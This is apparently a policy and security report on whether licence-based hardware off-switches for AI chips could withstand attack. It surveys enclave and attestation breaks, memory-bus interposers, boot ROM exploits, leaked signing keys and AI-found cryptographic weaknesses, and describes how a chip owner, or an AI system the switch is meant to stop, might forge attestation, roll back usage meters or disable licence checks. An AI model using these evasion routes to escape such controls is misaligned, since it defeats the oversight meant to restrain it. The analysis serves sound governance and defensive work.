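AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop a hypervisor from reading or changing a customer's memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat that protection. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash, which let an attacker load malicious microcode. Microcode runs beneath every program on the processor, including any licence check.

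Researchers reported several more software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can extract data from protected virtual machines, decrypted microcode updates and SMM memory. The attack relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier one.

During start-up, the AMD Secure Processor sets up the table that keeps the hypervisor out of customers' memory. *Mior* (2026), published in September, shows that a malicious hypervisor can interfere with the connections inside the chip so that this table is never properly set up, although the Secure Processor's checks still pass. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine, or obtain valid attestation reports for a false one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists server fixes for another flaw in these connections, which the company released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, nine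 months before *Mior* was published.

### The secret behind every firmware version

Attestation has to survive the discovery of flaws in old firmware. AMD's method resembles the one in Intel's Management Engine. Each SEV-SNP processor contains a permanent root secret *s*, and firmware with security version *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a value derived from it. In simplified form:

*s*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*s*)

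For firmware version *v*, the chip applies a one-way hash function, H, to the secret 255 − *v* times. Firmware version 5 can apply H once more to obtain version 4's value, but cannot reverse H to obtain version 6's. An attacker who takes over version 5 can therefore sign reports for version 5 and earlier, but a verifier who demands version 6 will reject them.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract *s* itself from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. The attack required full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware chip, both of which a data-centre owner has. Shen and Qin rewrote the chip through the BMC.

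Shen and Qin's attack exploited two mistakes together. The first was a flaw in the processor's boot ROM, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. AMD had contained the flaw by raising the firmware's version number, which worked as long as *s* stayed secret. The second was that AMD had stopped firmware from reading the fuses that store *s*, but not from writing to them. They recommend that future hardware block such writes and always check the stored value for errors.

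AMD published a notice about the boot ROM flaw in May 2026, but told Shen and Qin that the fuse problem needed no action because exploiting it depended on the earlier flaw. That reasoning is weaker because AMD cannot remove the earlier flaw from the boot ROM, and these processors still accept the old firmware. AMD's fourth- and fifth-generation designs include an extra check that stops attackers from exploiting the earlier flaw.

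### A circuit board under the memory module

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules that a technician can unplug. Researchers have attacked enclaves by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. The processor encrypts everything that passes through the interposer, but current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value even without being able to read it. The processor also cannot tell whether encrypted data is current or an old copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say Intel adopted this design to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

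Battering RAM was the cheapest of the 2025 attacks. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than €50 that redirects the processor to memory it should not reach. It worked on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024. Those fixes check for suspicious memory at start-up, so they miss the interposer, which behaves normally until the server is running.

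WireTap appeared at almost the same time and only read the memory's signals. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used about $1,000 of second-hand electronics to extract an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Chuang and colleagues, from the same universities, extended this in October 2025 to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000. They extracted a key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a report that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's core. SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel-signed enclave to certify their attestation keys, so stealing one key undermined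 both.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newest servers, which hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This protection was meant to stop software attacks and made no difference to an attacker connected to the memory bus. The researchers recovered signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer built from $159 of parts. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists Intel's server version of SGX as affected too. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow it down, which might have revealed the attack.

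De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch another customer's TDX virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory and restore the original settings. The victim's attestation still looked normal. They could also make a malicious virtual machine's attestation match that of a trustworthy one. An optional, stronger form of TDX protection would have stopped them from reading the customer's memory this way, but not from forging the attestation.

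### What happened to Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's confidential computing extends a protected virtual machine from the server's main processor to the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer checks an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed.

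This makes Nvidia's guarantee depend on Intel's. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel reports, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI work without any enclave protection and still passed the checks of an enclave service from the company Phala Network. They did not extract a key from the GPU or change its firmware.

Baker and colleagues consider signed records of a chip's work. A forged pair of reports would be a serious problem for a treaty that relied on such records, because the chip's owner might show inspectors a permitted program while the GPUs ran a forbidden one. Forged reports would not defeat an off-switch inside the GPU, because they could not restart a chip that had halted for lack of a licence.

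Unlike the servers in these experiments, AI accelerators have their main memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot slide a circuit board underneath it. We can infer little from this about other attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of Nvidia's system, warns that the system's complexity widens the attack surface, partly because Nvidia built it around older components. Much of the code is inside the GPU or available only in a form that outsiders cannot easily read.

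### What one stolen key can do

A stolen attestation key works on any computer, so the thief does not need to open a second server. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key they stole would let a hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

When Foreshadow was published, SGX's privacy protections made a stolen key more damaging. A verifier could confirm that a genuine Intel machine had signed a report, but not which one, so a key from one compromised machine could cast doubt on reports from all of them.

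An authority could limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and giving each chip's key only one licence at a time. An owner would then need 10,000 stolen keys to pass off 10,000 unregistered chips as registered. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, that would take 7,500 hours. If a technician cost $100 an hour, the total would be $750,000, or $75 per chip. Without a limit on reuse, one key might serve all 10,000 chips, and the equipment would cost about ten cents per chip. The register would make the fraud much more expensive, but an owner of that many AI chips could still afford it.

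The manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key, but only if it knows about the theft, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may go undetected. Replacing keys through a firmware update does not help if the thief has the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted, because the new keys come from the same secret.

Attestation can fail even when every key stays secret. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer could check a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send data to a different machine, because the protocol confirmed which software was running but not on which machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

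An operating licence is less exposed to this trick because, in Petrie's design, each licence is issued in response to a nonce from a particular block and does not work on any other chip. But an authority could still be deceived if it relied on attestation to decide whether a chip was in an approved building before issuing a licence.

Chuang and colleagues report that several services that use enclaves have responded by asking for evidence that a server is in a secure data centre, and some are preparing lists of individual processors they will accept. This is sensible for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's owner. With an off-switch, however, the owner may be the attacker, so inspectors would have to provide the evidence.

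### Attacks that manufacturers do not promise to stop

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no fix. This view is coherent for a cloud product because manufacturers expect the cloud company to guard its building, and they designed enclaves mainly to keep out hackers and dishonest administrators who work through software.

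AMD sometimes releases fixes for attacks it classifies as outside its products' threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack, on the Secure Processor, which required physical access. The fixes included one for third-generation EPYC processors, released on 2 December 2025. Firmware could help against that attack, but for the memory attacks, Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

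Customers already use enclaves in ways that the manufacturers exclude. Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain services that accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. One of them, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month or more. A dishonest operator could have used forged attestations to profit undetected from other people's transactions. Like a licensing authority, these services rely on enclaves to control people who possess the hardware.

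De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get physical access to a cloud server, such as rogue technicians, someone in the supply chain, or officials with a legal order. An AI chip's owner already has that access. A chip maker could therefore keep every promise about its enclaves and still leave an off-switch unprotected against the owner it is supposed to restrain.

A government could require stronger security guarantees. The main technical remedy is to restore randomized encryption and a check that data is current, both of which earlier versions of SGX had. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research. A licence checker needs far less memory, so it could avoid the problem by keeping everything it uses on its own piece of silicon, where no interposer could reach it.

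Inspectors would have trouble finding traces of these attacks. An interposer is visible while it is in the slot, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace. An owner could remove the interposer before an inspection and keep the stolen key. Seals might reveal that someone had opened the servers, if inspectors had fitted them before the owner got access.

### Breaking secrecy and breaking control

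Most people who attack enclaves want secrets, because enclaves exist to keep them. An off-switch has to stop a computation, and a stolen secret does not always help the machine's owner keep that computation running.

| Attack | Access | Read secrets | False attestation | Changed protected code or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Software | Yes | Possible with stolen keys | No |
| Plundervolt | Software | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
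| ÆPIC | Software | Yes | Possible with stolen keys | No |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Yes | Yes, on AMD | Yes |
| WireTap | Physical | Yes | Yes | No |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Software | Yes | Yes | Yes, on AMD's Secure Processor |
| SKYFALL | Software | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Mior | Software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DDRop | Physical | Yes | Yes, on Intel | Yes |

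An attack that only reads secrets can be a disaster for an AI company. Unmitigated Risk mentions HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights from an enclave, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes the theft of decision trees, a simpler kind of model, from both SGX and SEV. Neither attack would restart a chip whose licence had run out, and the main version of Petrie's security block has no secret to steal.

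False attestation falls between a breach of secrecy and a loss of control. It would not override a licence check, but it could lead the authority to issue a licence it should have refused. The authority could avoid this by relying on evidence that does not come from the chip, such as a recent inspection.

The attacks that changed protected code or data are the most direct evidence about control. If a licence check ran in a virtual machine that Mior could alter, the owner could make the check approve everything. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the processor that AMD uses as its root of trust, so a licence check there would have been just as vulnerable.

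A less obvious danger is that an attacker could make the chip read an earlier, larger figure for its remaining usage allowance, which would defeat the limit. DDRop shows that an enclave may accept outdated memory as current. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reports that a malicious hypervisor can cause a related problem on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors without added hardware. Nobody has published a test of such an attack on a licence meter. Petrie's design would avoid this particular weakness because each block keeps its count in its own circuits rather than in the server's memory.

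In an inspected data centre, the software attacks could be harder to deal with than the interposers because, like a break-in to SMM, they leave no physical trace. An authority that relied on server enclaves would have to keep the owner's staff away from the hypervisor and the BMC, which those staff need to run the data centre.

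## Can flaws be repaired after sale, and which locks have held?

A manufacturer can repair a flaw after sale if the flaw is in code it can still rewrite, such as firmware or microcode, as AMD did with Sinkclose. An update cannot rewrite a boot ROM or change a circuit, but it may block the route to a flaw there, as Intel's update did for the Management Engine. Leaked keys and old signed programs with known flaws are a separate problem, because a device keeps trusting them until they are revoked.

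### Permanent flaws in the boot ROM

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. It was the first published boot ROM exploit for an iPhone since 2010. The flaw was present in iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017), and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions.

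To use checkm8, an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer while it started, and the effect ended when the phone restarted. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, who wrote CERT/CC's notice on the flaw, knew of no practical solution except replacing the device. A thief without the passcode still could not read the data that Apple's Secure Enclave protected. That is reassuring for the victim of a theft, but the designer of an off-switch has to stop an owner from running unapproved code, which checkm8 allowed. Repeating the attack after each restart would be a minor nuisance in a data centre whose chips run for weeks at a time.

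Apple's next two generations of chips had a different flaw. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13, used in the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11. The A12 had been on sale for nearly eight years. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the cause seems to be a mistake in the hardware that handles USB connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the supplier Synopsys designed that hardware.

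The attack fails on the older A11 because its software corrects for the mistake, and on the A14 and later chips because they set up a memory protection properly. A newer boot ROM can therefore be weaker than the one it replaces. An extra defence in the A13 made the attack much harder, but Paradigm Shift eventually bypassed it.

In April 2018, 13 months after the Nintendo Switch went on sale, Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of its Nvidia Tegra processor. The ROM copied as much incoming data as the sender specified, the same kind of mistake Weinmann found in phone modems. Anyone holding the console during start-up could run their own code and read secrets stored in the chip's fuses. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports Temkin's explanation that Nvidia could make small corrections to the ROM in the factory but not afterwards.

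Cisco (2018) used the same processor in some of its products and released an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode the attack needed. Cisco's customers had good reason to install it, but a Switch owner who wanted to run unapproved software would have had no reason to install a similar update.

### Leaked keys and old software

Secure boot on a PC depends on a master key called the Platform Key, whose holder decides which other keys the computer will accept. The firmware company AMI generated test versions of this key, probably as examples for computer makers to replace, but many makers left them in. The security company Binarly discovered the problem, named it PKfail, and found hundreds of models with such a key. Attackers could defeat secure boot on these models from the operating system, without physical access.

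Binarly (2025) reports that the matching private key leaked in January 2023, when someone put AMI's reference code on GitHub. Binarly told CERT/CC about the problem in April 2024 and made it public in July. By then the problem had been in products for 12 years, according to TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. Users later submitted 10,095 firmware images to Binarly's free checking service. Binarly (2024) found untrusted keys in 791 of them, or about 8%, although people who suspected a problem may have been more likely to submit an image.

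The repair depended on each computer maker releasing new firmware. CERT/CC also points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key on affected machines. The key in Petrie's security blocks could not be replaced, because the manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit. If a chip maker left a test key there, anyone with the matching private key could license every chip in the batch for as long as the chips lasted. Inspectors could at least detect this mistake with little effort, by testing whether a few sample chips accept licences signed with the maker's test keys.

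Microsoft fixed the flaw that the BlackLotus malware exploited in January 2022, but ESET (2023) confirmed that the attack still worked on fully updated computers more than a year later. Microsoft had not withdrawn trust in the old software, which still had a valid signature. The NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* explains that attackers could therefore replace the corrected version with the old one.

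Secure boot has a revocation list of software that it should block despite a valid signature. BlackLotus' sellers claimed that Microsoft could not add the flawed start-up programs to this list, because hundreds of them were still in use. If a computer receives the new list before the corrected start-up program, it will not start. Old recovery disks and backups can stop working too. Microsoft therefore had to weigh the danger from BlackLotus against the risk of disabling its customers' machines.

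Rollback protection is a broader remedy. The device stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, often by blowing fuses in the chip that nobody can restore, and rejects anything older. This would have stopped owners from undoing Intel's 2017 fix for the Management Engine. But it also keeps an honest owner from going back to the old version if the new one has a serious fault.

Withdrawing a stolen licensing key would be harder still. An owner who had the key could keep an order to reject it from reaching their chips. If the authority stopped using the key, honest owners' chips would halt while the thief's kept running.

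If a key were stolen, a second public key in each chip would let honest owners carry on, but it would not stop the thief. Petrie's separate keys for different batches would limit the harm. With a million chips in 100 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 10,000 chips.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale on 22 November 2013, is the best evidence that a company can lock a device against its owner for a long time. Console makers often sell the hardware at a loss and recover the money through games, so copied games threaten the whole business. Chen (2019), who presented Microsoft's design, said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that buyers had modified every earlier console for piracy, while the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both held for nearly six years. But according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12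 Years After Release*, people already considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016.

According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft's designers treated the owner as the attacker. They trusted only the main chip and assumed that the owner could read or imitate everything connected to it, including the memory. Intel and AMD did not make this assumption for their server enclaves. In Microsoft's design, a security processor on the main chip supervises start-up, makes each key available only at the stage that needs it, and uses fuses to block old software. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600.

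Microsoft could also replace every layer above the boot ROM and change its keys. Breaking one version did not let an attacker run or decrypt the next, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). In 2024 two researchers released an exploit that gave control of the part of the system where apps run. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

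The Xbox One's boot ROM was the one part Microsoft could not replace, so its designers kept it to about 19 kilobytes of code and added random delays to make fault injection harder. Early in 2026 Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could defeat it by disturbing the voltage at two precise moments. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each disturbance a success rate of about 1%, so both work together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions of restarts. The attack gives control of every layer, including the ability to decrypt games, and Microsoft cannot patch it.

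So far the attack works only on the original Xbox One model and requires soldering. If each attempt took one second, 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours, and a machine could run them unattended once somebody knew the timing. TechSpot reports speculation about an add-on circuit that would automate the process. It also says the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One.

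The Xbox One's record may partly reflect a lack of interest from attackers. Sony sold twice as many PlayStation 4s, and since 2016 Microsoft has offered a developer mode in which owners can install their own apps. Kotaku repeats the argument that this mode removed the main reason to attack the console. The first Xbox had no such mode. Steil points out in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that a single lock kept out Linux, home-made software and copied games, so three groups were trying to break it.

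An off-switch could follow the Xbox One's example by requiring a licence only for very large training runs. Most owners would then gain nothing from an attack, but the few who stood to gain would be the richest. Microsoft's $600 target would be far too low against Petrie's attacker, who can spend $100,000 per chip.

### Why iPhones and bank cards have done well

Public jailbreaks, which remove Apple's restrictions on an iPhone, used to follow soon after each new version of iOS. By 2025 there was none for anything newer than iOS 16, according to iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*. In August 2026, 326 days after iOS 26 came out, a new version of the Dopamine jailbreak covered the first two releases of iOS 26, but only on phones with A12 or A13 chips (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine*, 2026). In October, iClarified (2026) still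 listed no public iOS 26 jailbreak for newer phones.

Better security is only one reason jailbreaking has declined, according to an iDownloadBlog writer who used jailbroken phones for 15 years. Apple also pays for reports of flaws, has hired talented people from the jailbreak community, makes it hard to return to older software, and has copied many of the features that people jailbroke their phones to get. Someone may still be able to break a current iPhone. In October 2026, Apple repaired a flaw in its older systems that it said attackers may have used against chosen targets.

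Bank cards get much of their protection from outside the card. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to produce a new code for each payment. The bank's computers check this code before approving most payments, and they can refuse a suspicious payment or cancel the card. Banks also replace cards every few years. A criminal who copies one card gets access to one account, up to its limit, until somebody notices.

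In all these cases one organisation controls the device and its updates. No single organisation had that control over PCs, so dozens of companies had to act to deal with PKfail and BlackLotus. Owners also lose something if they refuse to update. New Xbox games need new keys, iPhone users want new features, and an expired bank card stops working. A licensing authority could likewise refuse to license old firmware. But unlike a cancelled bank card, which is useless without the bank, an AI chip can keep computing without its maker once its owner has disabled the licence check.

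A narrow purpose also helps. A bank card does very little, and the Xbox One's security processor mainly controls start-up. The iPhone has a much broader job, and attackers continue to find usable flaws in it. An off-switch could be as narrow as a bank card and have a single maker. But unlocking a large cluster of AI chips could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas breaking one Xbox saves the price of some games.

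### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how owners use its graphics chips. In early 2021 people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid them for computing. To leave more cards for gamers, Nvidia designed its new $329 card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to detect mining and run it at half speed.

Nvidia told journalists that the RTX 3060's mining limit was "not just a driver thing". The driver (the software through which a computer uses the card), the chip and the card's firmware had to authenticate one another, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that Nvidia itself released a driver without the complete limit about a month after the launch. Mining speed rose from about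 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million.

Nvidia said a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to Notebookcheck. It withdrew the driver, but other sites kept offering copies. The damage was smaller than it first seemed because the driver unlocked only one card, according to HEXUS, which was little help to anyone with a large number of them.

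Nvidia put the limit on other cards too, and miners found software that got around it. In October 2022, a new driver removed the limit, which had officially been in place for about 20 months. TechPowerUp pointed out that Nvidia had left this change out of the release notes. Ethereum had stopped using mining in September, and Digital Trends wondered whether Nvidia had lost interest in the limit or wanted to clear its stock of old cards.

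Nvidia's cards had to tell mining apart from other work, which gave miners a chance to disguise it. An operating licence for all use of a chip would avoid this weakness because it would not need to recognise the kind of work. But a similar accidental release could still undo the licence's restriction. Chip makers need internal software that switches restrictions off for testing, and one such file with a valid signature can remove the restriction from products already sold. The makers of an off-switch would have to sign test software with a separate key that finished chips reject.

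Nvidia had imposed the limit on its own, so it was free to drop it when the commercial reason disappeared. FlexHEG's requirement that several states sign each firmware update would prevent one company from removing a limit by itself.

Owners of AI chips would also have a much stronger incentive to break a lock than the miners had. Doubling a card's mining speed was worth roughly the price of another card, or $3.3 million for 10,000 cards at $329 each. Bypassing RAND's throttle, which takes away 99% of a chip's performance, would restore nearly all of the chip's value, or almost $300 million for 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

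### Years to the first public failure

| Lock | In use from | First public failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limit | February 2021 | March 2021 | 1 month |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | August 2026, on older phones | 11 months |
| Nintendo Switch boot ROM | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2016 | Up to 3 years |
| iPhone boot ROM, A12 chip | September 2018 | June 2026 | Nearly 8 years |
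| iPhone boot ROM, A5 chip | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8 years |
| Secure boot with AMI's test keys | About 2012 | July 2024 | 12 years |
| Xbox One boot ROM | November 2013 | Early 2026 | 12 years |

Petrie and Aarne expect AI chips to remain useful in the most advanced development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after their replacements go on sale. A lock that lasted eight years would easily outlast that period. But manufacturers reuse designs, so a flaw discovered late in one chip's life may also affect much newer chips. When checkm8 appeared, it affected both the eight-year-old A5 and the two-year-old A11.

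The two 12-year entries have very different causes, so you can't tell from the number of years alone whether a lock was strong or neglected. Microsoft had built strong defences, and Gaasedelen needed new instruments and a great many attempts to get past them. AMI's test keys lasted as long because hardly anyone had checked which key their computer was using.

Someone may also break a lock privately well before the public learns of it. Temkin had planned to publish the Switch flaw in June 2018, but released the details in April because somebody else had disclosed it. Another group, Team Xecuter, was already developing custom software for the console that used the same flaw or a very similar one. An owner who found a way to run AI chips without a licence would have even more reason to keep quiet, since publication might bring inspectors or a repair. The times in the table are therefore upper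 limits on how long each lock held.

A new off-switch would have no public failures on the day it went on sale, even if it was flawed. Before relying on it, an authority could learn more by paying skilled people to attack it, as CNAS proposed with its public prize. The Xbox One is a reason to do this before production, because its boot ROM was the hardest part to break and the only part Microsoft could not repair.

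## What changes if the attacker is an AI system

Roche needed two years, with long pauses, to break Infineon's security chips, and Gaasedelen restarted an Xbox One millions of times. Few people can do such work, and their scarcity has protected many products whose makers did little to secure them. AI could remove that protection in two ways. A data-centre owner could use an AI system to find a way round the switch, and would supply the money, machines and physical labour. Or the AI system could itself be what the switch is supposed to stop, and would have only the access its operators had given it or it had gained on its own.

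### Finding flaws in code

In early 2025, AI was still assisting people with this work. Microsoft used its Security Copilot, together with conventional testing tools and manual review, to examine open-source bootloaders, the programs that load an operating system at start-up. It asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in one part of GRUB2, a bootloader common on Linux computers. Three were false alarms and one was not exploitable. The fifth was a calculation that could overflow, causing the program to reserve too little memory for the data it then copied.

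GRUB2's developers already had functions that prevented this mistake, but had not used them everywhere. Copilot helped find the same pattern in other GRUB2 files, and then in U-Boot and Barebox, two embedded-device bootloaders that share code with GRUB2. Microsoft reported 20 flaws in total, some of which could let an attacker bypass secure boot. It estimated that Copilot had saved the team about a week.

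The models of 2026 need much less help. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its staff tested it on. Google's and Anthropic's models independently found the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II. A manufacturer that hopes to keep such a flaw secret until it has a fix should worry that another model could find it too.

For an owner who wants to escape a licence, AI mainly reduces the need for experts. According to Dark Reading, exploiting Sinkclose took knowledge that probably only a state would have. A model that can supply such knowledge would let Ansari's commercial evaders attempt attacks that used to require government specialists.

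The evidence is weaker for chips than for software. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that mostly start from a chip's design files, which an outside attacker would not normally have. Experiments on a finished chip can also go only as fast as the chip, as in Hoang and colleagues' slow radio tests of modems. An AI system could run many experiments at once only if somebody gave it many chips.

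### Finding flaws in mathematics

An off-switch also depends on the mathematics of its signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

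HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another later worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

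The attack exploited a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find it. For the smallest HAWK keys, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product needed repair, but a chip maker that had already wired it into its licence checks could not have withdrawn it so easily.

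The price of a search matters as much as its speed. Few companies pay outsiders more than $100,000 for reporting a flaw, whereas Petrie's attacker, with a billion dollars to spend, could pay for thousands of searches like this one and accept that most would fail.

Anthropic also used the model on ciphers, which encrypt data rather than sign it. It improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full version remains secure. The model also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, but the result is a warning to anyone designing thousands of tiny security circuits, who might choose a compact algorithm to save transistors. Anthropic thinks many less-studied ciphers may contain weaknesses that AI will soon find.

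The other well-known result of 2026 concerns RSA, whose security depends on secret primes. On 19 September, Weis published the two prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Claude's help, in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year). Claude therefore sped up the engineering but did not provide a new way to factor numbers. The previous record, RSA-260, had stood for only 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

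Keys in real use are much longer. The usual formula for the running time of the best published method implies that factoring a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. At the speed Weis achieved, factoring a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years, or 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. RSA-2048 is therefore safe unless somebody finds a better method.

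### Which signatures still hold

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

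Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the schemes or publish their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum schemes by mid-2027.

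Outsiders have had to guess which schemes are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, suspects from the NSA's wording that elliptic-curve schemes with 256-bit keys are weak, and thinks that RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might do as a stopgap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was among those briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

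Others are more cautious. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so a scheme's absence from its list does not show that the scheme is insecure. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed in their statement that the weaknesses exist, but did not say how much the weaknesses help an attacker.

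| Signature scheme | Mathematics | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Lattices | Unbroken, and free of the undisclosed weaknesses |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | Unbroken, and free of the undisclosed weaknesses |
| RSA, 2048 bits or more | Factoring | No public break, but possibly affected |
| ECDSA with the P-384 curve | Elliptic curves | No public break, but possibly affected |
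| ECDSA with the P-256 curve, and Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | No public break, but Valsorda thinks they are broken or much weaker than expected |

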